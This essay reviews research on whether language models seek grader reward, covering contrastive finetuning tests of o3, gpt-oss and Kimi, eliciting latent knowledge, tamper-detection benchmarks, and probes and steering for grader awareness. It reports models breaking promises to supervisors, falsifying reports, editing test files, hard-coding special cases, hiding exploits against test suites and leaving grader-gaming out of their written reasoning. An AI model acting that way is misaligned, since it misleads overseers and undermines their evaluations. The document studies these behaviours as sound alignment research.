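The case for caution is that almost any manipulator can claim to be helping. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned before replying nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A person's later approval doesn't prove that the agent helped, since Bob the believer approves of what happened to him. A company that profits from engagement also has a reason to count profitable changes as improvements.

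*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) therefore distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in moral preferences by how they come about. A change that follows careful thought about all the relevant information should usually count, while one caused by overlooking some of that information may not. By this standard, it matters how the cook gets the diner to prefer fish. The cook might truthfully say that the beans are old, or it might secretly spoil them. Either way, the diner ends up wanting fish, and the form correctly records this.

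An experimenter could tell these cooks apart by changing the facts. If the beans are fresh and the fish is old, a cook that wants the diner to choose well will tell the diner so, even though fish is easier to serve. A cook that only wants the diner to like fish will keep quiet or find another argument for fish. This test needs facts that the experimenter can vary and the cook can see. It doesn't help much with questions such as whether Derek should become a poet, where there may be no fact that settles what he ought to want.

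## What have counterfactual tests found in language models?

The kitchen test distinguished the cooks by changing what a cook believed about the form, not the form itself. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. They change what a model believes its grader rewards, give it a task and see whether its work changes. The main experiment is by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for misaligned behaviour.

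### Putting the belief in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a new belief is to write it in the prompt. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains metadata, seemingly left there by accident, showing that a grader rewards even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in reinforcement learning, before any safety training, answered 4.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes many variants of this task. Late in training, o3 followed hints in metadata fields named "reward", "score" or "grade", but not in fields named "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply obeying whatever stood out. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that an audit was almost certain. When threatened with human review of its reasoning, it often decided that the threat was a bluff.

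A model that takes a threat for a bluff may also take a statement about the grader for a trick, so the tester doesn't control what the model believes. The model may also read the statement as a clue about what its developers want. According to the post, o3 often reasoned that its developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. A model that follows the hint for this reason is trying to please its developers, but the tester would count it as pursuing reward.

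Højmark and colleagues tested prompts more systematically. They gave models short Python exercises with a note saying that two parties, chosen from the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, wanted opposite coding styles. They then swapped the two parties in the note. When they also instructed a model to please one party above all, they could tell from its code which party that was, so the test can detect a known aim. Without that instruction, an early and a late version of o3 both favoured the grader, wherever in the prompt the note appeared.

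But the test couldn't show which version favoured the grader more. With the note in the user's message, the late version had the larger gap against users (69 percentage points, compared with 56 for the early version) but the smaller gap against leadership (48, compared with 50). With the note anywhere else, the early version had the larger gaps. The early version ranked higher on two of five other prompt-based tests, the late version ranked higher on two, and they tied on one.

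With the note in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 points against one rival and 40 against the other. The researchers then added a line naming the task "subtle_bug", which tends to make models think about whether someone is testing them. The gaps became −9 and −5, meaning GPT-5.5 now favoured both rivals over the grader.

Højmark and colleagues' main explanation is that models suspect a test and respond to what they think the tester wants. o3 did reason about the evaluation more often as its training went on, but the clearest cases, in which it identified the test and deliberately chose against the grader, were rare. More often, its reasoning included so many guesses about the test that nobody could tell which one determined the answer. The late version was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its aim.

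Part of this case against prompts is circular. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to make o3 more reward-seeking, and they fault the prompt tests partly for not showing that it did. GPT-5.5's reversal is a better reason to distrust the prompt tests, because it doesn't depend on how the versions of o3 should rank.

### Teaching the belief with invented documents

The alternative is *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training a model further on invented documents written as though some claim were true. The researchers first describe a fictional world in a few paragraphs. A language model extracts individual facts from this description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The model under test then learns to predict the text of these documents, as it did with ordinary text in its original training. When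 it later gets a coding task, the prompt mentions neither the grader nor anyone's preference.

Højmark and colleagues used three style choices that don't affect whether a Python program works: building a list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or a loop, using single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. In one of the invented documents, a script for an instructional video, solutions that consistently use list comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's code-quality checks.

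The documents describe only what each party wants and don't show how any AI model responded. If they had shown models obeying the grader, the model under test could have copied that behaviour regardless of its own aims.

This kind of training has become common in alignment research. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) mentions several ways to check how deeply a model holds the new beliefs, including questioning it over several turns and looking for signs of the beliefs in its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues asked their models directly what the grader preferred, and every version of o3 almost always answered correctly. They also scanned about 80,000 responses for signs that a model thought the planted facts were fake. They found one response, which suggested that the information about grading might be a "red herring". But the scan could only detect doubts that a model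 had written down.

### When one party's wish implies another's

The researchers first tried varying one party's preference at a time. One copy of a model learned from documents that a party preferred list comprehensions, and another copy learned that the same party preferred loops. The researchers tried this on models they had trained to please a known party, and the models' code changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

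The models' reasoning showed why. One model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional EU regulation favouring list comprehensions. It concluded that leadership would want its code to comply with EU law, so it used list comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*.

Suppose a cook learns that the restaurant's inspector prefers fish and starts making more of it. The cook may care only about the inspector's score. But a cook that cares only about the diner might do the same if it thinks the inspector is a good judge of what diners like.

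The method that Højmark and colleagues call *contrastive* synthetic document finetuning teaches a model that the grader and users want conflicting things, so the model can't satisfy users by satisfying the grader. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants list comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse.

### The gap between the two copies

Take a feature such as using list comprehensions. Let *R*₁ be how often the code has the feature in the copy that learned that the grader wants it and the rival party wants the opposite. Let *R*₂ be how often the code has it in the copy that learned the reverse. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the *contrastive gap*:

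$$\text{gap}=R_1-R_2.$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the rival has a gap of −100. A habitual model, whose style doesn't depend on what anyone wants, has a gap of 0.

One experiment measured how often a late version of o3 broke a promise in order to finish a task. It did so 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse, a gap of 78 points.

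For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate *R* to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), before subtracting. For the broken promises, this gives

$$\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13}-\ln\frac{0.09}{0.91}\approx 1.90+2.31=4.21.$$

The difference in beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68, which is *e* to the power 4.21.

Log-odds make it easier to compare features that start from different rates. A model that uses double quotes 90% of the time can increase that rate by at most 10 percentage points, however strongly it responds to the grader. A 10-point increase is a change of 0.41 in log-odds from 50% to 60%, but 2.50 from 89% to 99%.

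However, log-odds are very sensitive to small differences near 0% and 100%. They are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers add one imaginary response with the feature and one without it. Even with this adjustment, going from 0 to 3 cases in 300 changes the log-odds by 1.4, while going from 150 to 153 changes them by only 0.04. This made some results for Kimi K2.5 very uncertain, because the model almost never caught errors in one of the tasks.

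A simplified model shows what the contrast removes. Suppose the log-odds of using the feature are *b* + *g* + *d* when the model believes that both parties want it. Here *b* is the model's habit, *g* is the influence of the grader's wish and *d* is the influence of the rival's. A party that wants the opposite has its influence subtracted instead. Planting only the grader's wish, and letting the model infer that the rival agrees, gives a difference of

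$$(b+g+d)-(b-g-d)=2(g+d).$$

A model that cares only about the grader and one that cares only about the rival can therefore score the same. Planting opposite wishes gives

$$(b+g-d)-(b-g+d)=2(g-d),$$

which is positive for a model that cares only about the grader and negative for one that cares only about the rival. The habit cancels in both cases. But the contrastive gap is also zero when *g* and *d* are equal, so a small gap can mean that the model ignores both parties or that it cares about both equally.

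### Models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known trait. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. If the method works, each organism's gap should favour the party it was trained to please.

On short Python exercises, the grader, leadership and user organisms all favoured their own parties. For list comprehensions, the grader organism favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The grader and leadership organisms also mostly favoured their own parties in three more complicated kinds of coding task, but the user organism slightly favoured the grader over users, on average, in each of them.

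The researchers attribute this to the organism, not the method. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so the training had to overcome this tendency, and it did shift the gap towards users in all four kinds of task. The researchers also think the user organism learned its role less well than the others. When asked what it optimised for, it named users 82% of the time, while the leadership and grader organisms named their own parties 94% and 99% of the time.

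But in new workplace tasks, the user organism acted on its own party's wishes 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the grader organism and 70% for the leadership organism, so poor training may not be the whole explanation. Someone who tested the user organism without knowing its history could easily have concluded that it cared more about the grader. The change in the gap after training is therefore better evidence than the gap's sign. It is also less sensitive to flaws in the documents, because if the ones about the grader happen to be more convincing, they affect the gap both before and after training.

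### o3 during reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. The fourth party was the fictional EU law, which they expected to have the least influence.

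The copies did 14 kinds of coding task. Ten involved an ethical conflict, such as writing a compliance report that, if honest, would ground an airline's fleet. For this comparison, the researchers looked only at the code's style, not at whether the model behaved well.

Averaged over all 14 tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, whichever party was the rival. The table gives the probability, based on the data, that the late version's gap was larger:

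| Task | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python exercises | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer coding exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The increase was clear overall but weaker in some tasks, and the researchers don't know why. In the ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

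Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. Højmark and colleagues take this to mean that the language model hadn't simply become more responsive to every party. But in the simplified model, doubling every party's influence would double the grader's gap and barely change a gap that was already near zero. So the late version might have become better at using all the planted facts without giving the grader more weight than before.

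The late version mentioned the planted facts more often in its reasoning. To allow for this, the researchers looked only at responses that recalled at least one party's wish correctly and none incorrectly. The probability that the gap still grew was at least 0.997 against each rival. But this restriction left at most 1.1% of the early version's responses in each of the ten ethical tasks. The gap also grew when the researchers compared responses with similar amounts of reasoning, and when they used percentage points instead of log-odds.

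Another problem is that o3 hardly mentioned anyone's wishes except the grader's. In one transcript, the late version recalls that the grader wants single quotes but not that leadership wants double quotes. In cases like this, it may be acting on the only wish it recalls rather than overruling its developers. The recall check doesn't exclude such cases, because it accepts responses that mention only the grader.

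The researchers argue that models best remember the preferences of whoever they are trying to please. When asked which style EU law preferred, the leadership organism answered correctly only 27% of the time. After training on the EU documents alone, it was always right, so the documents about leadership had interfered. In a rerun of the original test, the organism recalled both preferences in 18% of its answers and still gave leadership's. But in another 33%, it attributed the wrong style to EU law, which looks more like confusion than loyalty to leadership.

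They haven't yet tested the grader against something as closely tied to programming, such as Python's official style guide. That would help show whether coding tasks simply remind models of graders more readily than of users or executives.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

In the promise experiment, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but the supervisor will grant access only if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can then keep its promise and leave the task undone, or break it and finish.

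| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise | 78 | 4.21 |

In one late transcript, the model recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It considered whether the task might be checking whether it kept its commitments, but decided that a grader running unit tests would fail an unfinished program. It then made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

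Before the finetuning, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so it may have already assumed this. Both sets of documents reduced the early version's rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both versions more honest in general. That would affect the individual rates, but it can't easily explain why the two conditions differ so much more in the late version than in the early one.

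The same pattern appeared when the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports. The late version's honesty depends heavily on what it believes about the grader. An inspector who saw only the 9% figure might miss this and conclude that the model usually keeps its word.

### Models that learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models that cheat on tests also seek reward. They used two models that Redwood Research had trained by rewarding code that passed unit tests, and both had learned to alter the test files. The invented documents covered only coding style, not altering test files.

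| Model | Average gap before training that taught cheating | Average gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These gaps are for list comprehensions in short Python exercises, averaged over the three rivals. A fixed habit of editing test files wouldn't make a model choose list comprehensions to suit the grader, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general. Redwood had independently judged that training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference between them. The larger gaps mostly persisted in the other tasks. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 in the promise task, where the gaps were small or negative and very uncertain.

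Kimi K2.5's weak response may be partly due to the documents, which describe OpenAI's grader and leadership, both of which are less relevant to a model from another company. gpt-oss-120b's 33 points come from the released model, before Redwood trained it to cheat, so the tendency to side with the grader is not confined to unfinished versions of o3.

### Weak points and later evidence

Finetuning can change more than the intended belief. In the workplace tasks, the three model organisms acted on their own party's wishes about 70% of the time before finetuning and 37% to 46% of the time afterwards, though they still favoured that party over the others. After finetuning, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b altered test files in 2% of cases, the same rate as the ordinary model, but it still passed a deliberately impossible test more often (39% against 16%) by writing special cases into its code.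 The method therefore measures a copy whose trait has weakened, and the original model could be more reward-seeking than its gap suggests.

If a new model shows no gap, this could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the planted beliefs had no effect on its work. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the documents and training right, and models that could recite a planted fact didn't always use it when writing code.

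Each reported rate comes from a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one of their earlier experiments five times with different selections of documents, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other. But any two selections shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation could be larger. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence about reinforcement learning comes from one training run.

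The method may also stop working as models improve. A more capable model might detect that the planted facts conflict with the rest of what it has learned. Developers could make this more likely, even by accident, if their training taught models to detect false documents.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, nor any contrastive test of a newer model. Højmark and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 only with prompts. They also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that assesses AI capabilities, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The evaluation shows that newer models target graders, but it did not test how their behaviour would change if they believed the grader rewarded something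 else.

A more recent experiment tests whether teaching a model its developers' rules keeps flawed rewards from teaching it to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, which included a rule never to game an evaluation. The model still learned to cheat when they then trained it in coding environments that could reward cheating. Continuing to reward it for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. Because they didn't vary what the model believed about the grader, the result doesn't show whether the model was seeking reward or had picked up a habit.

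Their other experiment gives a reason to compare models' behaviour instead of relying on their explanations. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. In 92% of its harmful answers, the model trained on the constitution first argued that its rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without this training did so in 34%. Teaching a model a rule can therefore change how it justifies breaking the rule without much changing how often it breaks it.

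### Beliefs about what people want

The contrastive gap measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes each party wants, not whether the model gives anyone what they really want. All the planted preferences were false, so even a model that wrote code to suit what the documents said users wanted was following a preference those users didn't have.

The "users" in the documents were also programmers worldwide who use AI, not the person asking for help. That person wanted a working function and hadn't mentioned quotation marks. So a model that chose the grader's style went against a general preference described in the documents, not a request from the person it was helping. The promise experiment comes closer to the conflict that matters, because the model breaks a commitment to the supervisor it is dealing with.

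Contrastive tests could help resolve the dispute over why the released version of o3 followed hints about reward less often than the late training version. In the discussion of the toy environment, one participant thinks safety training mostly reduced the behaviour for the right reasons, since OpenAI probably didn't train on tasks like this one. The post's author replies that some of the improvement came from o3 getting better at recognising alignment tests. A contrastive test would give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, because the prompt doesn't announce the conflict. Højmark and colleagues applied the method only to versions without safety training.

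A large gap also doesn't show whether a model wants its grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a post by one of the researchers, acknowledges that all their results fit both explanations. It proposes instead changing the model's belief about whether graders have any power over its ability to achieve its long-term goal. Only a model that values approval for its own sake should keep trying to please graders it believes are powerless. But the researchers would have to guess the model's long-term goal before they could write the documents.

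## Can behaviour alone settle the question, and what does evidence from inside the system add?

Contrastive finetuning works because the experimenters invented the wishes they planted, so they knew what each party was supposed to want. In harder cases, nobody can check this. Suppose a cook has watched diners for so long that it knows what they want better than anyone who marks its work, including the inspector, and the management asks it what tonight's diner wants. As long as the inspector is right, the cook will give the same answer whether it reports what it believes or what the inspector will write down, which has always earned it full marks.

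In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. The aim is to train a capable AI system to report what it believes, including about things that are latent (hidden from the people asking). The system might instead become a *human simulator*, which gives whatever answer a person would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues call this an *evaluation simulator*, because the judge could also be a program. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera and laser measurements to a person who can't interpret the laser points. The drone can therefore know far more about the objects around it, even though both have the same data.

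### Honest answers about hidden variables

Friedl and colleagues' weather reporter, the system with the jammed wind gauge, also has to answer questions about sunshine, which its station doesn't measure. Leaving out the question itself, the diagram looks like this:

```
                    ┌───────────────────────┐
                    │                       ▼
sunshine ───→ measurements ··→ answer ───→ reward
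```

Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can infer something about it from a report of warm, dry weather. But the developers see only the same measurements, so they can't make the reward depend directly on sunshine, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. Replacing sunshine with the diner's preference gives the reading diagram of the measurement-directed cook.

An answer *y* is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more likely, given what it sees:

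$$P_A(Y=y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\;\ge\;P_A(Y=\hat y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\quad\text{for every }\hat y.$$

Here *P*_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. A football referee who follows a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who falsely believes the linesmen have taken bribes and therefore overrules a correct call.

An agent is *robustly capable* if it finds a policy that maximises the training reward no matter how the environment changes. Ward and colleagues call such an agent robustly optimal.

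Honesty and truthfulness can coincide in capable enough agents. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations determine the answer, its best guess is always correct above some level of capability. Developers might therefore reward true answers to questions they can check, and hope the agent will also be honest about the rest.

### Why correct feedback is not enough

The hope fails because another policy earns the same reward. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Suppose every label in training is right, but the system will later see code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Write *Y* for whether the code is correct, *E* for the engineer's verdict and *D* for the system's answer. The proof compares two objectives:

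$$U=1\ \text{if } D \text{ is the likeliest value of } Y,\qquad\qquad \tilde U=1\ \text{if } D=E,$$

with a score of 0 otherwise. It then goes as follows:

1. In every training situation, the likeliest truth is also the likeliest verdict. The same policies are therefore optimal for both objectives.
2. Consider an agent that pursues the second objective with perfect skill in every situation. In training, it is also optimal for the first objective.
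3. In some situation outside training, the engineer makes a mistake that the agent can predict. The agent gives the engineer's wrong answer there, although it could have given the right one.
4. If the training process would accept any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce this one.

No training process of this kind can therefore guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

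Errors in the training feedback can favour dishonesty if the agent can predict them. Suppose the inspector records the diner's wish wrongly 10% of the time, at random. After a "beans" form, the diner wants beans with probability 0.79, and the inspector will record "beans" with probability 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1, or about 0.73. "Beans" is the best answer whether the cook aims to report the diner's wish or to match the inspector's record, so these errors don't favour dishonesty. But suppose the inspector writes "fish" every Friday, whatever the diner wants. A cook that answers honestly loses marks on Fridays, and the highest-scoring cook is one that predicts what the inspector will write.

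Friedl and colleagues prove that with predictable errors like these, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This result is stronger than the other one but needs more assumptions, such as that the agent's answer affects only its reward and that no single policy is best under all conditions.

### Ways around the theorem

The impossibility theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not that this is likely. Training could favour honest agents for reasons unrelated to their scores, for example if honest answers were easier to learn. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but gives no reason to expect it.

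Developers could also add correctly labelled training cases where the evaluator used to err. But an agent that predicts the improved evaluator would not be penalised on them, and the theorem still applies wherever the improved evaluator is wrong.

A third option is to distinguish among high-scoring agents by how they arrive at their answers. The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't apply when training also depends on how the agent reaches its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting this feedback from interpretability methods, which study a model's internal workings.

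They also make the problem easier than it is by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. If an advanced system has no concept matching the developers' question, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

Economists have ways to get people to reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. But this only works if the auctioneer hands over the object. Friedl and colleagues want a system that stays honest even when nobody rewards it for a particular answer, as when a chatbot talks to a user after training.

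### From the weather to what people want

Friedl and colleagues prove their theorem for questions that have true answers. We can apply it to people's preferences by analogy, treating the preference as the hidden variable and the evaluator's verdict as the reading. The honest agent then corresponds to the preference-directed cook, and the evaluation simulator corresponds to the measurement-directed one.

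The central step of the proof applies here even without the analogy, because it holds for any two objectives that agree throughout training and diverge elsewhere. If ratings are right in training but wrong in some later situation, training on ratings alone can't guarantee that the agent will act on people's preferences.

Other parts of the comparison fit less well. The diner may have no settled wish, whereas the sun either was or wasn't shining. Serving fish for a month can also change what the diner wants, while a weather report has no effect on the weather. And an honest cook needn't be preference-directed. It could truthfully say that the diner wants beans and that it is making fish because the form says "fish". Solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge would therefore let testers trust the cook's answers, but it wouldn't change the cook's aim.

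The theorem also limits what training can guarantee, not what a tester can find out. If a tester knows the truth in a case where the evaluator is wrong, the agent's answer shows whether it follows the truth or the evaluator. This works only if the agent believes that the mistaken evaluator, not the tester, is marking its answer.

### What many interventions can reveal

A tester who can change the situation in many ways learns much more than one who only watches. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that performs well under enough changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. As Friedl and colleagues restate the result, this implicit model comes arbitrarily close to the true one as the agent's performance approaches the optimum. The result holds for almost all environments where the best decision depends on conditions and the agent's decision affects only its utility.

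The kitchen shows how choices can reveal beliefs. Suppose the experimenter tells a preference-directed cook each night how accurate the form is, and records when the cook starts following a reading of "beans". Let *p* be the probability that the cook gives to the diner wanting beans before it sees the form, and *q* the form's accuracy. The cook makes beans when

$$pq>(1-p)(1-q),\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q>1-p.$$

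If the cook switches at an accuracy of 70%, the experimenter can work out, without asking, that the cook must have started out giving beans a probability of 0.3.

But this inference assumes that the cook cares equally about pleasing both kinds of diner. A cook that thinks fish and beans equally likely, but cares 2.33 times as much about pleasing someone who wants fish, would also switch at 70%. The experimenter can distinguish the two cooks with another intervention, announcing that tonight's diner is equally likely to want either dish. If both cooks believe it, the one that cares equally about both kinds of diner switches at 50%, and the other still switches at 70%.

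Behaviour under interventions can therefore reveal a lot about an agent's beliefs if its aim is known, or about its aim if its beliefs are known. Richens and Everitt's result takes the agent's utility as given. Bellot, Richens and Everitt relax this assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) and derive bounds on what an agent will do in new situations. Friedl and colleagues point out that these bounds cover only aims that stay statistically correlated with the intended one as conditions change. A jammed form breaks that correlation, so the bounds don't cover that case.

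### Detecting tampered measurements

Researchers can go beyond behaviour by drawing on what a model has learned about the world. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets for practising this. Each example includes several measurements of an outcome. When all of them indicate that the outcome occurred, a detector has to determine whether it really did.

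One collection of short Python programs describes a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the protector fixes the shine reading and the description before the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond after it is gone.

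The training data includes 5,000 *trusted* examples, which stand for cases people understand and whose measurements are always right. The other 20,000 examples are *untrusted*: their measurements can be wrong, and the detector doesn't get the true answers for them. About 10% of the untrusted examples are *fake positives*, where every measurement wrongly indicates a diamond, and about 40% are real positives.

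The trusted examples alone can't settle what a detector learns, for the same reason as in Friedl and colleagues' proof. On every trusted example, "the diamond is in the vault" and "all the measurements indicate that it is" are either both true or both false. A detector that learns the second rule will do perfectly on those examples and accept every fake. Roger and colleagues found that the model could easily learn to tell real diamonds from fakes when they also gave it the true answers for the untrusted examples. Getting it to do so without those answers was hard.

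A second collection uses stories in which an AI system must make a certain profit by a deadline. GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged whether the company really had the money and what an auditor's three checks would find. In some stories, the AI system fakes the bank's website instead of earning the money. In others, it commits fraud or hacks computers to make a real profit, so a detector can't succeed just by flagging shady behaviour.

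The score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. Roger and colleagues' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the collections but did not score perfectly. The researchers created the mismatches themselves instead of training a model to tamper, so their results show how hard detection was for language models in 2023 when someone other than the model had arranged the tampering. A model that had learned to tamper might represent its own actions differently.

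### Looking for the grader inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it is thinking about its grader. They can start with its written reasoning, but this can be incomplete. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two training versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases, but wrote about the grader in only 30% to 32%. Newer models may also have more control over what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

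A model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may show what its writing leaves out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, describes a search for signs of *grader awareness* in that model's activations. The researchers recorded activations at fifty random points in each of tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning. They used a *natural language autoencoder* to translate the activations into short descriptions, and a Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader.

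In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions mentioned grading although neither the prompt nor the model's text did. A second classifier looked for "exploitative" awareness, where the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. It found this in 0.5% of all the episodes, including some where the prompt mentioned grading.

Anthropic calls this evidence preliminary and doesn't trust the exact rates. The true figure could be higher, since the researchers examined only a small part of each episode, or lower, if the translations or classifiers were wrong. The 5% is an average over training, so the released model's rate may differ. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the evaluators in the company's assessment come largely from the same family of models as the one under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

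Even a perfect translation of a model's internal states would not show what effect its awareness of a grader has on its behaviour. A model may represent a grader and still act the same way, like a student who knows an essay will be marked but writes it no differently.

### Represented is not the same as used

Researchers often look for a variable in a model's activations by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the variable from those activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

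A probe meant to detect a preference may instead detect a measurement of it. Suppose a cook's memory stores what the form says and nothing else about the diner. A probe that reads this memory will identify the diner's wish 90% of the time, because the form is right 90% of the time. Someone who saw only this accuracy might conclude that the cook represents the preference. Testing the probe on nights when the form is wrong would expose the mistake, because the probe would be wrong on all of them.

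Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied a case where models represent what someone wants but often fail to act on it. In each pair of messages, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. One message makes clear that they want recognition, the other asks for blunt criticism, and both end in the same words.

A probe could identify whether a sender wanted recognition or feedback from the activations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, just before it replied. The probe was 100% accurate, even on phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier that used only the words in the messages did no better than chance on those phrasings. But when senders wanted recognition, the model still offered unrequested feedback in 35% of its replies.

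The probe worked equally well on all six models that Kwon compared, but only three often gave unwanted feedback. The other three respected the sender's wish for recognition between 82% and 93% of the time. The probe's accuracy therefore didn't predict which models would act on what the sender wanted. A tester can't conclude that a model is preference-directed because it clearly represents the user's preference, or that it is measurement-directed because it represents the grader.

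*Steering* tests whether a model uses a representation. Researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, and observe whether the behaviour changes. This is an intervention, like setting the questionnaire's reading from outside, but it changes a variable inside the agent.

A simplified model shows why probing and steering can disagree. Suppose that the activations at some layer form a list of numbers **h**, and that later layers respond only to the weighted sum **r** · **h**. Adding α times a direction **v** changes this sum by

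$$\mathbf r\cdot(\mathbf h+\alpha\mathbf v)-\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf h=\alpha\,(\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf v).$$

If **r** · **v** is zero, steering along **v** has no effect, even if **v** separates the two kinds of message perfectly. This can happen because the probe may rely on information in **h** that later layers don't use.

Kwon ran into this problem at the layer where the probe worked best. Steering along the average difference between the two kinds of message didn't produce the intended behaviour there, and tended to make unwanted feedback more common. Steering along a direction taken from a probe at a later layer made Qwen2.5-3B respect the wish for recognition 98% of the time, up from 65%. Three people who judged a sample of replies without knowing which were steered found a similar improvement, from 71% to 100%.

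However, the steering pushed the model towards giving recognition, rather than simply making it pay more attention to the sender. Steering strong enough to fix the problem could make the model give recognition even when the sender explicitly asked for feedback. So the experiment shows that this direction can control the behaviour, but it doesn't show that steering made the model care about what people want.

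### Steering against grader awareness

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a similar experiment on grader awareness. The researchers used a different version of the underlying model from the one Anthropic released, and the company warns that results for the final model could differ significantly.

The researchers first sorted coding tasks from training by how easily a model could exploit an AI grader. Hidden grader awareness was more common in the high-risk tasks, and exploitative awareness appeared almost only there. Both became more common in these tasks as training went on. Results from probes broadly matched those from the translated activations, while a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

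The researchers found directions for steering by comparing the model's activations on short phrases. One phrase described the assistant writing code, and others added that it was in training and a grader would mark its work, or that it was exploiting an AI judge. The researchers then weakened these directions while the model worked on high-risk tasks, but little enough that the quality of its output hardly fell.

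The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or declare that it was following the user's instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour on these tasks, and the drop was largest for the direction most specifically about exploiting a judge. The content of its solutions seemed to change little, though the researchers didn't measure this.

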